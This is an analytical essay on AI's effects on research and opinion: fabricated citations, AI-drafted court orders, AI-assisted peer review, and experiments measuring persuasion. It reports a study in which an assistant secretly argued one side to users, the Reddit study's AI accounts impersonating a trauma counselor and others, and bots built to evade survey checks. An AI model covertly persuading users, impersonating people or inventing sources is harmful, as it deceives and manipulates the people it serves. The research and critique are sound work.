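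Medicine has the same problem at a lower rate. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared each reference with the official record for its identifier, and called it fabricated if they couldn't find the title in any of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first two months of 2026.

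The largest estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They did not try to decide which individual references were fake:

1. They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used an AI model to remove references to things that aren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched.
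3. They searched Google Scholar for the rest, and accepted a reference if they found the work or consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before ChatGPT, and treated the excess as AI inventions.

| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 (share of all references) | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
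| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most appeared one or two at a time in otherwise normal reference lists. The rate was higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the view that AI caused the rise.

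The two biomedical estimates are far apart. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. Part of the gap is probably because the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million, a restriction noted in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Invented articles often have neither. Zhao and colleagues also count real papers whose titles an AI has garbled beyond recognition. I would trust the direction of the trend in both studies, but not the exact rates.

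Errors in the auditing software can look like fabrication. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier claim that 17% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers led nowhere. The software had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces and stray text corrupted valid identifiers. When İlter checked the papers' source files, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, 11 of them in two papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because they subtract the rate from before ChatGPT, which cancels out reading errors that were equally common then.

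In a careful audit of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 suspicious references but verified only 30 as fake. But at the one conference with two years of data, the number of verified fakes rose from 3 to 17.

### How fakes get through review

Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

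The 85% figure covers only preprints that reached publication. It leaves out papers that journals rejected for fake references, so the share of all submitted fakes that journals miss could be lower. Naddaf and Quill report that a company selling a reference checker flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. One journal editor told them she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references. For arXiv, Zhao and colleagues used 30,981 rejected manuscripts for comparison and estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past the moderators.

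Publishers rarely correct papers after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit. Other papers were already citing some of the fake references, and some had appeared in the systematic reviews that doctors rely on.

### Copying, and ghosts older than chatbots

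Researchers have long copied references from each other's papers, and repeated misprints show it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of two people independently making the same misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is too low if only one digit is wrong, since there are just 36 ways to get one digit wrong. Even so, 78 identical errors out of 196 are too many to be a coincidence, so nearly all of the people who made that error must have copied the reference from someone else.

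If *D* is the number of different misprints and *T* is the total, then at least *T* − *D* people copied. Giving everyone else the benefit of the doubt, the share who consulted the original or another trusted source is at most about

R = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

A fuller model, in which people who copy can also add new misprints, gives 0.22 or 0.17, depending on its assumptions. These estimates are the source of the well-known claim that only about 20% of people read what they cite.

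The evidence that researchers copy citations is much stronger than the evidence about whether they read the papers they cite, since a physicist who had studied a paper for years might still copy its page number from a colleague's list. Estimates of copying also vary by case. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later review by Simkin and Roychowdhury, describes a study by Broadus that put the share of copied citations at 23%, and one by Hoerman and Nowicke that found six copies among seven papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that Broadus missed people who copied from a third source.

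When authors copy an invented reference from other papers, the copies make it easier to follow an argument but harder to identify who used AI. If ten papers cite the invented Hartley and Osei, the reference has clearly spread, but perhaps only the first author to cite it used a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' method would probably miss this case, and is most likely to count the most widely copied inventions as real, because its third step accepts a work that several papers cite.

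Some ghost references, the librarians' term for citations of works that don't exist, also seem to be older than chatbots. Tay investigated one with 43 citations on Google Scholar and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suggests that someone misremembered a paper or merged two similar ones, but warns that the citing papers came from such poor sources that their dates may be wrong.

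Google Scholar can make a nonexistent paper look real by creating an entry for it based only on other papers' reference lists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about one such paper, it said that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that merely cited it. A person who checks a reference with a chatbot may therefore get an answer based on another copy of the same error.

The *Lancet* audit allows a rough estimate of how many recent fabricated references have older causes. The 2023 rate was 4 per 10,000 papers, which mainly reflects causes other than AI, because AI-assisted papers would mostly have reached PubMed Central from mid-2024. By early 2026 the rate was 56.9. If the other causes stayed constant, they account for about 7% of recent fabricated references, and something new accounts for 93%. AI is the obvious candidate, but Topaz and colleagues say that more activity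 by paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts and can use AI themselves, may have contributed.

### What one fake reference proves

A fake reference in a recent paper is good evidence that someone used an AI and that nobody checked the reference. It doesn't show that the AI supplied the surrounding argument, let alone that the paper would have reached a different conclusion without the AI.

In early 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a *Nature* article under his name that he had never written. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to find references, and that this one was a corrupted suggestion from a language model, left in by accident. He said it did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected the reference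 to cite the preprint. We know from his admission that the false reference came from a language model, but it probably had no effect on the paper's findings.

A paper can contain a tracer even if its authors did all the reading and reasoning themselves. Some authors ask a chatbot to format a list of real works, and it changes titles or DOIs.

An AI can also defend a bad argument by citing a real paper that doesn't support it. This worries me more than invented citations, because checking that the paper exists won't catch the problem. Zhao and colleagues think it is also more common, and researchers are still developing reliable ways to detect it.

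### From a brief to a court order

The clearest published example of a likely AI invention reaching an official decision is in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Appeals of Georgia. A husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, who had moved to Texas, by publishing a notice. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 she asked it to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

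1. The husband's lawyer opposed her request in a document that cited two cases that don't exist, along with other fake ones.
2. The trial court held a hearing and refused to reopen the divorce. Its order relied on the same two cases.
3. The wife appealed and pointed out that the cases were fictitious.
4. The lawyer's reply ignored this and gave 15 citations, of which 11 were either invented or irrelevant to the point. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.
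5. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum.

The two cases show that material from the lawyer's document reached the order. But the order states that the lawyer had prepared it, so she may have written both texts, and the judge may only have signed the order.

The appeals court said the irregularities suggested that an AI was involved, but it could not establish this and made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order. To support that suspicion, it noted that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, and that researchers had found chatbots wrong at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. The similarity between the two figures is weak evidence of AI use, because a chatbot's error rate on such questions doesn't predict what share of a brief's citations will be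 fake. The number of nonexistent cases is much better evidence.

We also don't know whether the fake cases changed the decision. The judge might have refused the wife's request anyway because of what was said at the hearing, and the appeals court had no transcript of it. The appeals court didn't need to settle this, because an order that rests on nonexistent law is defective whatever the judge would otherwise have done. The court said the defect prevented it from reviewing the merits. A new hearing comes closer to testing the influence of the fake cases, since the same dispute would be heard without them. But it wouldn't be a clean comparison, because everyone involved would know why the first order was thrown out.

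### Two federal judges

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out errors, and later confirmed that their staff had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and that Neals's order quoted passages that weren't in the cases it cited. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools.

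Two federal judges issued orders that, between them, misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges said the rulings had skipped their offices' usual review (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025).

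These cases are better evidence than *Shahid* of where the text came from, because the judges named the tools. The only evidence on whether the AI influenced the rulings is the judges' word. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges said the errors had not affected their overall rulings. That may be true, but a judge who has already ruled has an obvious reason to say so, and people who had written with a biased AI assistant also denied its influence, though their opinions had shifted.

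Drafts from before and after the staff used AI would be better evidence. Even the published version of a faulty ruling can become harder to find after a judge withdraws it. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to restore their original orders to the public docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

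### Reviews written with AI

Peer review gives researchers many similar decisions to compare. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews and scores even for papers it rejects. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used this data to study whether AI-assisted reviews affected acceptance.

Researchers ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. It had wrongly flagged 1.7% of reviews from earlier years, so they subtracted that rate and estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews with AI assistance. About half of the papers received at least one such review.

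On a scale from 1 to 10, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average than those in human reviews of the same papers (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper had different scores, the AI-assisted review had the higher score 53.4% of the time.

To see whether this changed decisions, the researchers compared pairs of papers:

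1. They took each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, for example one with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8.
2. They looked for papers with the same number of reviews, all by humans, in which all but one of the scores matched. A paper with scores of 5, 6 and 7 would qualify.
3. From these they chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content.
4. They compared how often the conference accepted the two kinds of paper.

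They found matches for 2,580 papers. ICLR accepted those with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often, which would be about 80 extra acceptances if the reviews caused the difference. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points above a baseline acceptance rate of 73.6%.

A larger effect on borderline papers makes sense, because one generous score won't change the outcome for a very weak or very strong paper. The statistical evidence is modest, though. The *p*-value was 0.024 for both results, and the borderline group was one of seven score ranges the researchers examined. A standard correction for seven tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.007.

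The bigger problem is that reviewers chose whether to use AI. Busy reviewers may tend to be lenient, because finding serious faults takes time, and may also use chatbots more. If so, papers with AI-assisted reviews would do better even if the AI only corrected the reviewers' grammar. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers, and matching pairs of papers has the same weakness. GPTZero also can't distinguish reviewers who asked the AI for a verdict from those who asked it to polish their own, as Russo Latona and colleagues acknowledge.

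### A randomized trial at ICLR 2025

The following year, ICLR let researchers randomly assign AI feedback on peer reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, divided papers into three equal groups, with none, half or all of their reviews eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private suggestions. It suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages the reviewer might have missed, and flagged rude remarks. Reviewers knew that the suggestions came from an AI and could ignore them.

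Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison isn't perfectly randomized, since the system posted nothing on 3,521 of the reviews assigned to feedback, mostly because they were already good. But even if reviewers revised none of those, the full groups would differ by 13 percentage points, so the feedback clearly caused many of the revisions.

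The trial also recorded the AI's suggestions and each review before and after the reviewer received them, which gives unusually direct evidence of whether reviewers adopted them. One reviewer had complained that a paper didn't go beyond image classification. The AI proposed asking how the method might be adapted to detecting objects in images, and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer added those questions almost word for word. The paper's authors couldn't see the AI's feedback, so they would have read the questions as the reviewer's own.

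Thakkar and colleagues used another AI to compare the texts and estimated that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been assigned to receive feedback.

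All this had little visible effect on decisions. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference in how much reviewers changed their scores. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. If a third of the 11,553 papers were in the control group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The effect on acceptance could therefore be as large as the one in the 2024 study.

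The two studies don't contradict each other, because they examined different things. Thakkar and colleagues analyzed acceptance by intent to treat, which means they compared papers by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the feedback arrived or anyone used it. A difference between those groups would have to come from the feedback or from luck. But the feedback came after the reviewer had formed a judgement, and the system wasn't supposed to add new ideas. Russo Latona and colleagues studied reviews that people had chosen to write with AI, some of which may have taken their whole verdict from a chatbot. Their result is more relevant to ordinary AI use, but it is weaker evidence of cause.

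### What conferences found and did in 2026

By ICLR 2026, AI use had become common in peer reviews. The Pangram detector classified about 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to a *Nature* story summarized in Ben's Bites' *Pangram Labs*. Part of the increase since 2024 may be due to the use of a different detector.

The conference also began to act on tracers. GPTZero, the company behind the detector, screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. The program chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations and that they rejected any with hallucinated references, but would not say how many they rejected. An AI's output therefore changed the decision on the rejected manuscripts.

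Another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offered authors AI feedback before they submitted their papers. ICML says this let them fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments. An AI may now suggest an experiment to an author and then help a reviewer praise it, and the review alone wouldn't show that an AI had suggested the experiment.

Matched comparisons like the one from 2024 will also get harder, because they need papers that only humans reviewed. If half of all reviews involve AI, and AI users are spread randomly across papers, only about one in 16 papers with four reviews will have no AI-assisted review. A conference could instead choose papers at random and ask one reviewer of each to use an AI, while asking reviewers of the other papers not to. Detecting a change of 3 percentage points from a 31% acceptance rate would take about 3,800 papers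 in each group, fewer than ICLR handled in 2025. It would take more if reviewers ignored the instructions, and the organizers would have to accept chance deciding which authors got an AI-assisted review.

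## How can belief change be measured when people use AI in daily life?

Researchers can measure belief change in daily life by giving people a chatbot to use for their own purposes, randomly varying what it argues, and surveying everyone afterwards. In the best study of this kind so far, eight weeks of subtle persuasion had about a tenth of the effect on opinions that one openly persuasive conversation had. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero, so researchers need large samples, good records of who saw the argument, and some assurance that survey answers came from people rather than programs.

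### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a custom-built assistant. It could search the web and write code, much like ChatGPT, and newcomers could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

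- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
- 632 people kept the unmodified assistant until the final survey, when they had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy with a separate chatbot.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant could bring up a basic income only when the conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

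Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instruction group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen the policy mentioned, though the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Most other political topics would have given the assistant even fewer chances to mention them, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

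The researchers measured how far opinions moved towards the side the assistant had argued, so shifts for and against the policy couldn't cancel out. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from just below 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. In weekly surveys, the researchers found no clear effect at any point and no sign that one was building up.

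### From assignment to exposure

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so the average includes the four in ten people who never encountered the topic. That is the right number for a regulator who wants to know the average effect of such an instruction across all of a company's users, but it understates the effect on the people who heard the argument.

Comparing exposed with unexposed people inside the hidden-instruction group wouldn't solve this. People who often ask a chatbot about jobs and money may already think differently about a basic income from people who ask it for recipes. Velez and colleagues instead estimated the complier effect, which is the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment:

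complier effect = intent-to-treat effect / rise in exposure.

They counted people as exposed if the assistant had argued its assigned side to them at least once. Assignment raised that share by 51 percentage points, so the complier effect is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

To see why the division works, take 100 people in the hidden-instruction group. Suppose 51 of them heard the argument because of the instruction, and the instruction did nothing to the other 49. The whole effect must then come from the 51. An average of 0.034 across 100 people gives the same total as an average of about 0.07 across 51.

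The calculation depends on two assumptions besides random assignment:

1. The instruction changed opinions only through the conversations that the researchers counted. This is the exclusion restriction, and it probably isn't quite true here. Some participants heard about a basic income only in replies that hedged or didn't take the assigned side. If those replies moved anyone, the calculation credits the movement to other people and makes the complier effect too large. Counting every mention as exposure would bring the estimate down to roughly 0.06.
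2. Nobody heard the argument only because they *didn't* get the instruction. Statisticians call this monotonicity, and it is safe here, because only about 1% of people with the unmodified assistant ever had such a conversation.

The complier effect also applies only to people whose conversations gave the assistant a chance to make its argument, so it may not hold for someone who never discusses money with a chatbot.

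On average, people in the hidden-instruction group rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 higher on seeming biased. Dividing the first figure by 0.51, as before, gives about 0.25 among people who heard the argument. So the assistant raised suspicion more than it changed opinions. People in the hidden-instruction group were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The message count is weak evidence of loyalty because the researchers were paying for conversations.

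### Why hearing the argument did so little

Even among people who heard the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation, so rare exposure can't be the whole explanation. The passages were also short. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably matters too. Participants in the open conversation gave their opinion minutes later, while someone in the hidden-instruction group might have heard the argument a month before. In the survey experiments on conversation, only about two fifths of the effect remained after a month. Velez and colleagues found a complier effect of 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.09 for openings within seven days. They warn against reading these figures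 as causal, because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about during the experiment, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time.

An earlier side experiment on the same platform supports the idea that hidden persuasion works better when people are discussing the subject. For about a week in July, the researchers instructed the assistant either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to ask about it. The participants didn't know that the assistant had a side. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, or about 60% of the original effect. It was 0.06 to 0.08 over most of the following weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this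 experiment in advance.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They couldn't simply count each person's persuasive conversations, for the same reason they couldn't compare exposed with unexposed people. Instead, they predicted each person's exposure by replaying conversations from the first four weeks through an assistant with the hidden instruction and recording how often it raised the policy. The prediction used only what people had said before random assignment, so the treatment couldn't have affected it.

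The prediction worked, in that participants in the top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But they were no more persuaded. The researchers cite this as evidence that the argument did little even when people received it, but the study was too small for the comparison to show much. Participants averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations overall and the effect was 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third. With roughly 840 people in each third, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the expected difference itself.

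### How many people such a study needs

The sample-size formula for the proposed experiment on speakers and listeners works here too. If the effect *d* is in standard deviations, σ is 1, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where 15.7 is a more exact value for the earlier 16. For *d* = 0.034, that is about 13,600 people, all of whom would have to use the chatbot for months.

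Asking for people's opinions beforehand cuts the number sharply. Most of the variation in a final survey comes from differences that existed before the study began, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier answers predict. If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation, the required number falls to (1 − R²) of what it was. Several earlier surveys are better than one, because a careless answer in one week matters less when the researchers can average it with others. Suppose any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.8. With *k* earlier surveys,

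R² = 0.64k / (1 + 0.8(k − 1)).

| Earlier surveys | Variation explained | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13,600 |
| 1 | 64% | 4,900 |
| 3 | 74% | 3,500 |
| 6 | 77% | 3,100 |

Most of the precision comes from the first survey. Velez and colleagues used six earlier measures of opinion, along with other information about participants. Without these, the standard error for the 2,566 people who took the final survey would have been about 0.040. It was 0.018, so the earlier information removed about 80% of the variation and reduced the required sample to about 2,700 people per group.

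They had about half that. If the true effect is 0.034, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time with a two-sided test, or about 60% of the time with the one-sided test they had registered. Their result was significant on the one-sided test (*p* = 0.025), but an identical study could easily fail to find a significant effect.

Low exposure was the main reason for the shortfall. If only a share *c* of people hear the argument, the average effect is multiplied by *c* and the required sample by 1/*c*². With *c* at 0.51, the study needed nearly four times as many people as if everyone had heard the argument.

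### Dropout and answers meant to please

Some people drop out of long studies, and they may be the ones who changed their minds or grew suspicious. In the eight-week experiment, 81% of each group took the final survey, and the people who stayed looked similar across groups. That is reassuring, but those who left could still have differed. For the effect on all participants to reach even 0.1 standard deviations, the missing 19% would need to have moved by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the open conversation produced.

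Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. This is a bigger problem for the open conversation. People who had just had that conversation were well aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so some of the 0.36 could be politeness.

A disguised follow-up reduces that risk. For *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans discuss US support for Ukraine with a chatbot in December 2024. With about half of them, chosen at random, the chatbot tried to move them towards keeping support at its current level, the middle of a seven-point scale. About a month later, Walter invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated survey. It repeated the question about Ukraine, but used a different researcher's account name, a new layout and extra questions on other subjects. Walter found that polarization fell immediately by about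 20 percentage points, and the effect was still statistically significant in the follow-up.

People who don't connect the second survey with the first have little reason to give answers that would please the first researcher. But three in ten participants didn't return, and a few of those who did may have recognized the question. Disguising the second survey also prevents researchers from asking whether people remember the chatbot's argument, at least until they have given their opinion. In Walter's comparison, the control chatbot was instructed to leave people more confident in their existing view, so part of the difference between the groups may have come from the control chatbot pushing people away from the middle.

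Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of 0.034 lasted.

### When researchers can't control the chatbot

Most people will never use an AI assistant set up by researchers. To study the AI people do use, researchers can vary access to it, encourage people to use it, wait for something to interrupt its use, or follow people in their daily lives.

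Randomizing access is the most direct of these methods. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) applied it to chatbots that act as friends, but examined effects on people's social lives rather than their opinions. In studies of opinion, the main difficulty is that people in the control group can use another AI. They may ask ChatGPT about a basic income, for example, which makes the groups more alike.

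The participants in the eight-week experiment could do this too. More importantly, its control group also had an AI, so the 0.034 measures only what the hidden instruction added. If the unmodified assistant already leaned towards one side, it would have influenced everyone in the study, and comparing the groups would not have revealed that influence.

Encouraging people to use AI interferes less with their habits. A researcher might email a random half of 2,000 school board members and suggest that they ask their usual chatbot about closing a school. Suppose 35% of those who get the email ask, compared with 20% of the others. The researcher can divide the difference in average opinion between the two groups by 0.15 to estimate the effect on members who asked only because of the email. But the study needs 1/0.15², or about 44, times as many people as one in which everyone follows their assignment,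 so 2,000 board members would be far too few. The email must also not change opinions by itself, for example by making members think harder about closures.

Bans and outages create unplanned comparisons. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks. A researcher with regular opinion surveys from Italy and a similar country could subtract the other country's change in opinion from Italy's. If support for some policy fell by 3 points in Italy and 1 point in the other country, the estimated effect of the ban would be −2 points. This assumes that opinion in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Replacing the single comparison country with a weighted blend of countries, like the blend of words used to study "delve", could make that assumption more believable.

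Banning a chatbot wouldn't make its effect on beliefs any easier to see. A ban stops new conversations, but people keep the arguments they have already taken in, and some will switch to another chatbot. Suppose a ban in Italy prevents 1% of Italians from discussing a particular policy with a chatbot, and each conversation would have moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Average opinion would then change by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that change by comparing Italy with another country would take about a million people in each. The effect of a one-day outage would be even harder to detect.

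A sudden change in what a chatbot argues might be more useful, because it affects everyone who uses the chatbot. During the Grok episode of May 2025, daily surveys of Grok's users and other chatbots' users could have shown whether the two groups' beliefs about South Africa diverged. But such an episode quickly reaches the news, and the coverage also affects people's beliefs.

In a diary or data-donation panel, people record their AI use or hand over their chat histories, and answer regular surveys. These panels capture ordinary behavior in detail. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes one such panel by Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg, who followed 28 new users of the companion chatbot Replika for 12 weeks with surveys every two weeks and regular interviews. It also discusses a study in which people who spent longer talking with ChatGPT were lonelier. That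 study had no control group, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

Opinions raise the same difficulty. If Joan asked a chatbot about the closure because she was already having doubts, her diary would show a conversation followed by a change of mind, whether or not the conversation caused it. Diaries also depend on people noticing and remembering what they got from an AI. Donated chats avoid that problem, but people with embarrassing chat histories may refuse to share them.

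### Survey answers written by AI

All of these designs except the Reddit experiment below rely on survey answers, which AI can now write. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that took surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and income. It typed with plausible mistakes, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

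Programs whose answers don't depend on the treatment would make an effect look smaller. If they supplied 20% of the answers, a true effect of 0.36 would appear as 0.29. Programs that guess the hypothesis are a bigger problem when the effect is small. If 3.4% of respondents were such programs, and each shifted its answers by one standard deviation in the expected direction, they could produce an effect of 0.034 on their own.

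Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common such answers are. They first tested 211 people in person, and kept only the checks that real people rarely failed. One looked for typing that was too fast or too even. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which a program reads and a person can't see. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five best checks varied enormously:

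| Source of respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of these failures probably came from people who pasted in text. Zhang and colleagues also challenged outside experts to build programs that could pass the checks. Every program built by someone who hadn't seen the checks was caught. One designer with full knowledge of them built a program that the researchers never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. The program would lose money on surveys, but someone willing to pay could still use it to distort a poll.

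Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstated the danger and treated several risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. But the figures from Zhang and colleagues partly support their argument, since Prolific did about as well as the in-person group. Walter recruited from Prolific, so his results are probably more reliable than if he had used Mechanical Turk.

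Recruiting named people also helps. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that the threat is greater when anyone can opt in than when researchers choose the participants beforehand. Velez and colleagues sent each voter a single-use code, which makes it hard for one person to enroll many programs as participants. But the code can't stop a real voter from having an AI fill in the surveys.

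People who mix their own answers with an AI's are harder to deal with. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. In a study of AI influence, this confuses the AI's effect on survey answers with its effect on beliefs. If Joan asks a chatbot how to answer a question about the closure and pastes in its reply, the researcher will record the chatbot's argument as her belief. She may not believe it, or may come to believe it only because answering the survey led her to consult the chatbot.

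### The Reddit experiment

Researchers can avoid surveys and paid volunteers by trying to persuade people who don't know they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 17% of ordinary AI comments earned a delta, as did 18% of those tailored to the poster's inferred age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. The rate was 9% for comments from a model trained to imitate successful posts on the forum, and 3% for human comments.

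The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI comment each post received, so the similar results for ordinary and tailored comments are good evidence that tailoring made little difference. The comparison with humans is much weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to a human or an AI, and software chose each AI comment from 16 drafts. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left only 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. A delta is also a public courtesy given on the spot, so it may not reflect what the person thinks a month later.

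The bigger objection was ethical, because neither the posters nor the forum's moderators had agreed to the experiment, and the forum banned AI comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful.

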